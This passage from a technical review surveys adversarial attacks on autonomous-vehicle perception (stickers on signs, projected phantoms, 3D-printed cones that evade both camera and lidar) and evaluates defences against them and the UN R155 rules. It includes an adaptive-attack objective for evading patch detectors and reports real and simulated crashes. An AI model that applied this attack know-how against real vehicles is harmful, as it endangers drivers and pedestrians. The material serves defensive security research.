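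Even among these 21 studies, most of the vehicles were simulated. Only four studies list a real vehicle as the system under attack. Two used cars (Jing and colleagues' Tesla and the cars in the phantom tests) and two used drones. Outcomes included following a false lane line, freezing, braking suddenly and hitting an object. Only one study reported collisions with pedestrians. An average success rate across such different outcomes would mean little.

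### What each kind of test can establish

No single design covers everything from the ink on a patch to the behaviour of many different cars.

| Test | Keeps real | Leaves out | Can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern added to photographs | Background scene | Printing, the camera's effect on the pattern, driving | Whether the model makes an error, across thousands of scenes |
| Printed pattern, photographed | Ink, light, camera | Tracking, planning, vehicle movement | Whether the error survives printing and the camera |
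| Closed-loop simulation | Often the driving software | Real surfaces, sensors and tyres | Whether an error can change the driving, over many runs |
| Overlay on a moving vehicle | Background, vehicle, most camera noise | Printing, and glare and blur on the pattern | Whether a real vehicle acts on the error |
| Real pattern, car's display recorded | Pattern, camera, sign recognition | The car's driving response | Whether that car reports the wrong sign or none |
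| Real pattern, car drives itself | The whole chain at one site | Other cars, sites and software versions | Whether that car can be misled under those conditions |

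## Defences and how well they hold

A defence can be part of the vision model, compare frames or sensors with one another, or limit what the vehicle does with the model's output. Researchers often test a defence against existing adversarial patterns, but an attacker who knows about the defence can compute new ones to get past it, which is called an adaptive attack. A defence tested only on existing patterns may therefore be much weaker than it looks.

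### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, the model learns from altered images paired with the correct answers. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of the report. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the largest loss the attacker can cause, averaged over the training data $D$. In practice, the computer attacks each batch of training images with PGD, using the current model, and then trains the model on the results. This makes training several times slower.

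Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. The network they trained with it classified about 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, and about 46% after PGD changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. An ordinary network of the same design classified about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but fewer than 4% of the attacked ones.

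The 46% already assumes an attacker who has the trained network's parameters. That attacker can do better with a kind of change that the training did not include. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) points out that adversarial training requires the developer to know the type and size of the change in advance. A network trained on faint changes across the whole image may have little protection against a bold sticker.

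Bouzidi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a driving planner whose developers had hardened it with more varied training images, a milder defence than adversarial training. On one recorded drive, a patch pasted into the images lowered this planner's performance by 10.2%, the smallest drop among the planners tested, but it remained highly vulnerable to digital attacks. Another planner lost at most 3.3% to patches across a larger set of drives but also did badly under digital attacks. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute its small loss to the difficulty of computing one patch for many scenes, and do not take it as evidence of robustness.

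### Finding and masking patches

Another defence uses a separate program to find regions of the image that resemble a patch, and to blank them out or repair them before the detector processes the image.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 patch defences, using 13 attacks, 11 object detectors and 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. How accurately a defence located the patch was a poor guide to how well it worked, probably because a mask that covers a patch on a stop sign also covers part of the sign. The average precision for the attacked object was a better guide, because it shows whether the detector could still find the object. Training existing defences on the new collection of patches improved them by about 15%.

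An attacker who knows the patch finder can include it in the optimisation:

$$\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \mu\, D_p(x+\delta).$$

Here $D_p$ is the patch finder's confidence that the image contains a patch, and $\mu$ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. In the benchmark, adaptive attacks could get past existing defences to a substantial degree. Defences that had complex or random components, or that checked for properties shared by all patches, held up relatively well. Random components probably help because the attacker has to find a pattern that works for many possible random choices.

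Guo and colleagues tried several defences against the patches that made vision-language models report a false stop sign. PAD, the most effective defence designed for patches, reduced the attack's success rate, but not to near zero.

### A guarantee from two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser, the defence developed by Xiang and colleagues, does not need to find the patch. It works with any image classifier, in up to three steps:

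1. The program covers one part of the image with a mask and classifies the rest. It repeats this with the mask in every position from a fixed set. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, the program takes each minority label in turn. It keeps the mask that produced the label and adds a second mask in every position. If the label stays the same throughout, the program outputs it.
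3. If no minority label passes this test, the program outputs the majority label.

The masks have to be large enough for at least one of them to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each side, the spacing $s$ and mask width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p+s-1.$$

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the masks are 64 pixels wide and placed at 33-pixel intervals. Thirty-six masks are enough to ensure that at least one completely covers any square patch occupying up to 2% of the image.

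The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask covers it completely and the classifier labels that masked image correctly, so the first round can't be unanimous for a wrong label. A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it passes the second round, because the first mask has already covered the patch. The program therefore outputs the right label whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

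On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best version of the defence classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without it. The guarantee against a patch covering 2% of the image held for 62.1% of images, up from 26.0% for the best earlier defence. On a ten-class subset, it held for 96.4%. An attack on one of the remaining images might still fail, but the proof does not rule out success.

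An attacker can break the assumption about size or shape. The guarantee no longer applies if the patch is larger than the developer planned for, but planning for larger patches lowers the ImageNet figure, to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one half as wide and half as tall as the image. In a test on 500 images, the guarantee held for 45.8% of them against two patches covering 1% of the image each, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch. In a picture cropped to a stop sign 75 cm wide, a patch covering 2% of the picture would be about 11 cm wide. The smallest patches in Hingun and colleagues' road-sign benchmark were 25 cm wide and would cover about 11% of such a picture. Light projected onto the whole sign would leave no clean region for the masks to preserve.

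Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only one label for one image. A vehicle also has to locate objects, follow lanes and estimate distances. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in an image, but the list does not include their locations. Checking whether the guarantee applies also requires the correct label, which a vehicle does not have on the road. Because successive frames are so similar, the guarantee might be absent throughout a vehicle's approach to a sign.

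The method is also slow. In its most accurate setting, it took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9.3 m. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds, or 1.1 m of travel, but reduced the share of images with a guarantee to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video, or running the masked classifications in parallel on several processors.

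### Comparing frames and camera views

As a vehicle approaches a stationary object, the object should grow in the image at a predictable rate. If it is $w_t$ pixels wide at distance $Z$, and the vehicle travels at speed $v$, its width after a time $\Delta t$ should be

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\,\frac{Z}{Z - v\,\Delta t}.$$

If a car drives towards a sign at 12 m/s and its camera records 20 frames per second, a sign that is 45 pixels wide at 20 m should be 46.4 pixels wide in the next frame. Software can flag a sign that suddenly appears at full size, jumps sideways or is labelled differently from frame to frame.

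Checks for consistency across video frames help against phantoms that appear for a fraction of a second. They do little against a sticker on a sign, because it moves and grows in the image exactly as the sign does. Ma and colleagues' attack on trackers also produced gradual, plausible movement. Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears, which makes hiding a real sign harder but also preserves a false one.

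Many consistency checks use a detector's boxes and labels, which an end-to-end driving model does not provide. *AD²* describes a small network that uses only camera images. It converts each image from three overlapping cameras into 64 numbers. One part of the network then compares the three views with each other, and another compares the current frame with the previous one. The network classifies the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or faint pixel changes that make a detector report objects that aren't there.

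In CARLA, these attacks could severely impair driving. The study scored driving from 0 to 100 by multiplying route completion by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Blur in every frame reduced the score of one agent, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13. With blur in about two frames per second, the score still fell to 36.

The detector identified all 4,450 test samples correctly, each a pair of successive frames from the three cameras. A larger competing network identified 98.1% correctly. The new detector took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, so speed would not be an obstacle. But the test samples, though from a different route, came from the same simulator as the training data and contained the same three attacks. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the detector would work on unfamiliar attacks or with real cameras.

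The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but a true false-alarm rate of about 0.2% could still produce that result. At 20 frames per second, that rate would mean a false alarm roughly every 25 seconds. The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. They suggest switching to a backup controller or stopping safely after an alarm, but leave this to future work, so the detector never influenced the simulated driving.

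### Checking whether a sign is made of light

Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters to recognise the projected signs that had fooled a Tesla. After a detector has found a sign, four small networks each examine one cue:

- The light network checks whether the sign is unusually bright.
- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
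- The surface network looks for textures that a sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves.
- The depth network uses the movement of pixels between frames to judge the shape and position of the object.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four and classifies the sign as real or phantom. The defence uses several networks so that it doesn't rely on one obvious cue. A single network might learn, for example, that phantoms are too bright, and miss one with normal brightness.

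Nassi and colleagues filmed real signs on city streets at night, and recorded phantoms by driving past projections on nine surfaces. With the threshold set so that GhostBusters rejected no real signs in the test, it recognised 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network. It reduced the phantoms' success rate against seven sign detectors from 81–99.7% to less than 1%. Each check took about 1.2 milliseconds. However, the test images came from the same sets of recordings as the training images, so GhostBusters may perform worse on new streets and surfaces.

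The researchers also tried eight attacks that used full knowledge of the networks. The combined system was more accurate than any of the four networks alone, by an average of more than 50%. The surface's shape and texture also affect a projected image, and headlights can wash it out. A smooth, flat board in a plausible place removes some of these difficulties for the attacker. Real signs are flat too, so depth is a weaker cue for spotting fake signs than fake pedestrians.

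GhostBusters only examines signs that a detector has already found, so it cannot recover a real sign that coloured light has hidden from the detector, as happened in the experiments by Lovisotto and colleagues. It may also miss a printed false sign, which would lack the unusual brightness of many projections.

### Lidar, radar and maps

Lidar measures distance directly, so a sticker that changes only an object's colours has little effect on it. Radar can likewise detect many solid objects whatever they look like. If a vehicle brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, it misses the obstacle only when both fail:

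$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{lidar misses, given that the camera does}).$$

Suppose an attack makes the camera miss an obstacle 90% of the time, and the lidar independently misses it 1% of the time. Both then miss it only 0.9% of the time. If one object can fool both sensors, the lidar may miss the obstacle almost every time the camera does, and most of the protection from using two sensors is lost.

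To resist phantoms, a vehicle could instead react only when both sensors agree. It would then ignore a projected pedestrian, but it would also miss a real one if either sensor failed. The phantom tests suggest that just having other sensors is not enough, since the Tesla braked for projections despite its radar.

Additional sensors help less with signs. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that sign recognition depends mainly on cameras. Lidar may confirm that a board stands beside the road, but it usually can't show whether the board carries the right message. A map of permanent signs could alert a vehicle to a stop sign that its camera missed, but the vehicle would need to know its position accurately. The map would be less useful for temporary signs at roadworks.

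Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested whether one object could fool both sensors. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface while simulating the effect on the camera image and the lidar measurements. The resulting cone looked slightly worn or broken. An attacker would need full knowledge of the perception software to design the object, but would then only have to 3D-print it and leave it on the road.

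The adversarial objects went undetected in more than 91% of cases. The tests covered three types of object, with 100 recorded driving scenes for each, and used the fusion software of Apollo and Autoware.AI. About 75% of attacks still worked when the attackers tried an object designed for one fusion system on another. In a driving simulator, a vehicle running Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none.

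The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar mounted on a real vehicle failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but that test did not include a camera. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only in a miniature set-up, where the object escaped detection at 17 to 18 of 20 positions. Neither test had a vehicle driving itself towards the object. Fusion still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a suitable shape as well as a pattern.

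### Limits on what the vehicle does

Checks that run after the perception software can stop its errors from becoming dangerous. For instance, a controller can reject sudden steering or keep the car at a minimum distance from other vehicles. In Wong and colleagues' simulations, a GPS-based rule overrode the output of fooled networks.

*AD²* tested Interfuser, a driving agent with a safety controller. Faint pixel changes reduced its driving score to 35 at worst, compared with 1.1 for Transfuser, which had no safety controller. A stronger attack, blur in every frame, reduced Interfuser's score to 1.5. Interfuser was cautious even without an attack, and stopped so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. The safety controller may not explain the whole difference between the two agents, because they differ in other ways and the scores come from one route.

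Romano Martinez and colleagues tested two vehicle-level defences against altered stop signs in CARLA. The first replaced constant braking with the deceleration needed to stop within the distance to the sign, given the vehicle's speed. The software estimated that distance from the sign's height in the image. The second used a side camera that triggered full braking when it detected the sign.

At 85 km/h, the car stopped about 4 m before an unaltered sign and 10 m past an altered one. With adjusted braking, it stopped 7 m before the altered sign, and with the side camera, 3 m before it. With both defences together, the car also braked for altered signs in other virtual towns. In one case it began braking only 25.6 m from the sign and took 2.55 seconds to stop. A car braking steadily from 85 km/h would travel about 30 m in that time, so this one would have passed the sign unless it was driving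 more slowly.

The attack in these tests delayed detection but did not prevent it, which favours both defences. If a pattern hid the sign until the car was 8 m away, the car would need a deceleration of about 35 m/s², far more than its tyres could provide. An attacker who knew the braking rule could also try to make the detector draw a box that is too small. If the box were half as tall as it should be, the estimated distance would double and the planned deceleration would be half what the car needed. Romano Martinez and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about either defence.

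Automatic emergency braking can provide a separate check if it uses its own sensors. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, it prevented far fewer collisions when it received the same altered images as the cruise control. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. They add that even a successful emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision. Emergency braking also isn't designed to make a car obey a stop sign at an empty crossroads.

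### Whether drivers notice

The last safeguard is often a person who can take over. *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) reports an online survey of 100 car owners in the United States. The participants rated pictures of a normal stop sign, an altered stop sign, a clean road, and a road with the dirt-like patch designed by Sato and colleagues. Nobody told them that some pictures showed attacks.

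The participants could tell the altered objects from the normal ones, but they did not seem to understand what the changes might do to a self-driving car. On average, they leaned towards thinking the car's software would still recognise the altered sign and the lane lines, and they were especially overconfident about the dirty road.

Each participant then watched one simulated drive of about 11 seconds. In the stop-sign video, the car failed to recognise the sign and overshot it, yet 54 of the 57 viewers wrote that it had stopped at the sign. Only three mentioned that someone had tampered with the sign. In the other video, the car swerved off course on the dirty patch and hit a truck. Most of the 43 viewers blamed a software error, and several thought the patch was ice. Neither group generally believed that an attack was the cause.

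A driver can brake or steer without recognising an attack, and viewers of both videos said they would want to take over. Noticing the error in time is the more serious problem. Of those who saw the crash, 79% wanted a warning from the car. But a car can only warn about errors that its software detects, and a fooled network may give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Even a prompt warning might come too late for some attacks, since Sato and colleagues' patch moved a simulated car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds.

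The survey cannot show how quickly people would react on the road. The participants were not driving, and the sign may have been hard to see in the video. Zhang and colleagues also point out that many human drivers overshoot stop signs, so the violation may have looked normal. They recommend repeating the study in a driving simulator.

### Tests on moving vehicles

Of the defences described here, only the emergency braking and collision warnings built into production cars have been tested in closed loop against attacks on real vehicles. They did not prevent a collision in either Zhou and colleagues' Lexus or Sato and colleagues' Toyota. In the Toyota test, the researchers injected the errors in software. Each test used one car and light or soft obstacles, which may be harder for such systems to detect than another car.

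The evidence for the other defences comes from image files, recorded video, stationary objects and simulation. Manufacturers may have tested similar measures on the road without publishing the results.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 sets rules for approving a vehicle type's cyber security and the manufacturer's system for managing it. The version published in the Official Journal of the European Union (*UN Regulation No. 155*, 2025) is in force and includes amendments up to Supplement 3. It defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" which may harm a system, an organisation or a person. An altered road sign could fit that definition.

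The rules leave much of the choice of defence to the manufacturer. According to a 2019 meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, the drafters wanted manufacturers to manage security systematically and did not aim to specify technical solutions or list every risk. The regulation's Annex 5 lists threats and countermeasures. For approvals first issued before July 2024, a provision reproduced on the same site requires another appropriate measure if one from the annex is not technically feasible.

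The regulation covers sensors, at least according to *What is UN R155?*, a summary by the security company VicOne that lists attacks on them among the risks of external connectivity. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), an amendment in force since January 2024 also improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, the use of false signals or data. However, changing a sign that a working camera then records accurately is different from interfering with a sensor or sending false data. Whether a manufacturer has to protect a car against adversarial stickers therefore probably depends on its own risk assessment and on how the approval authority judges it.
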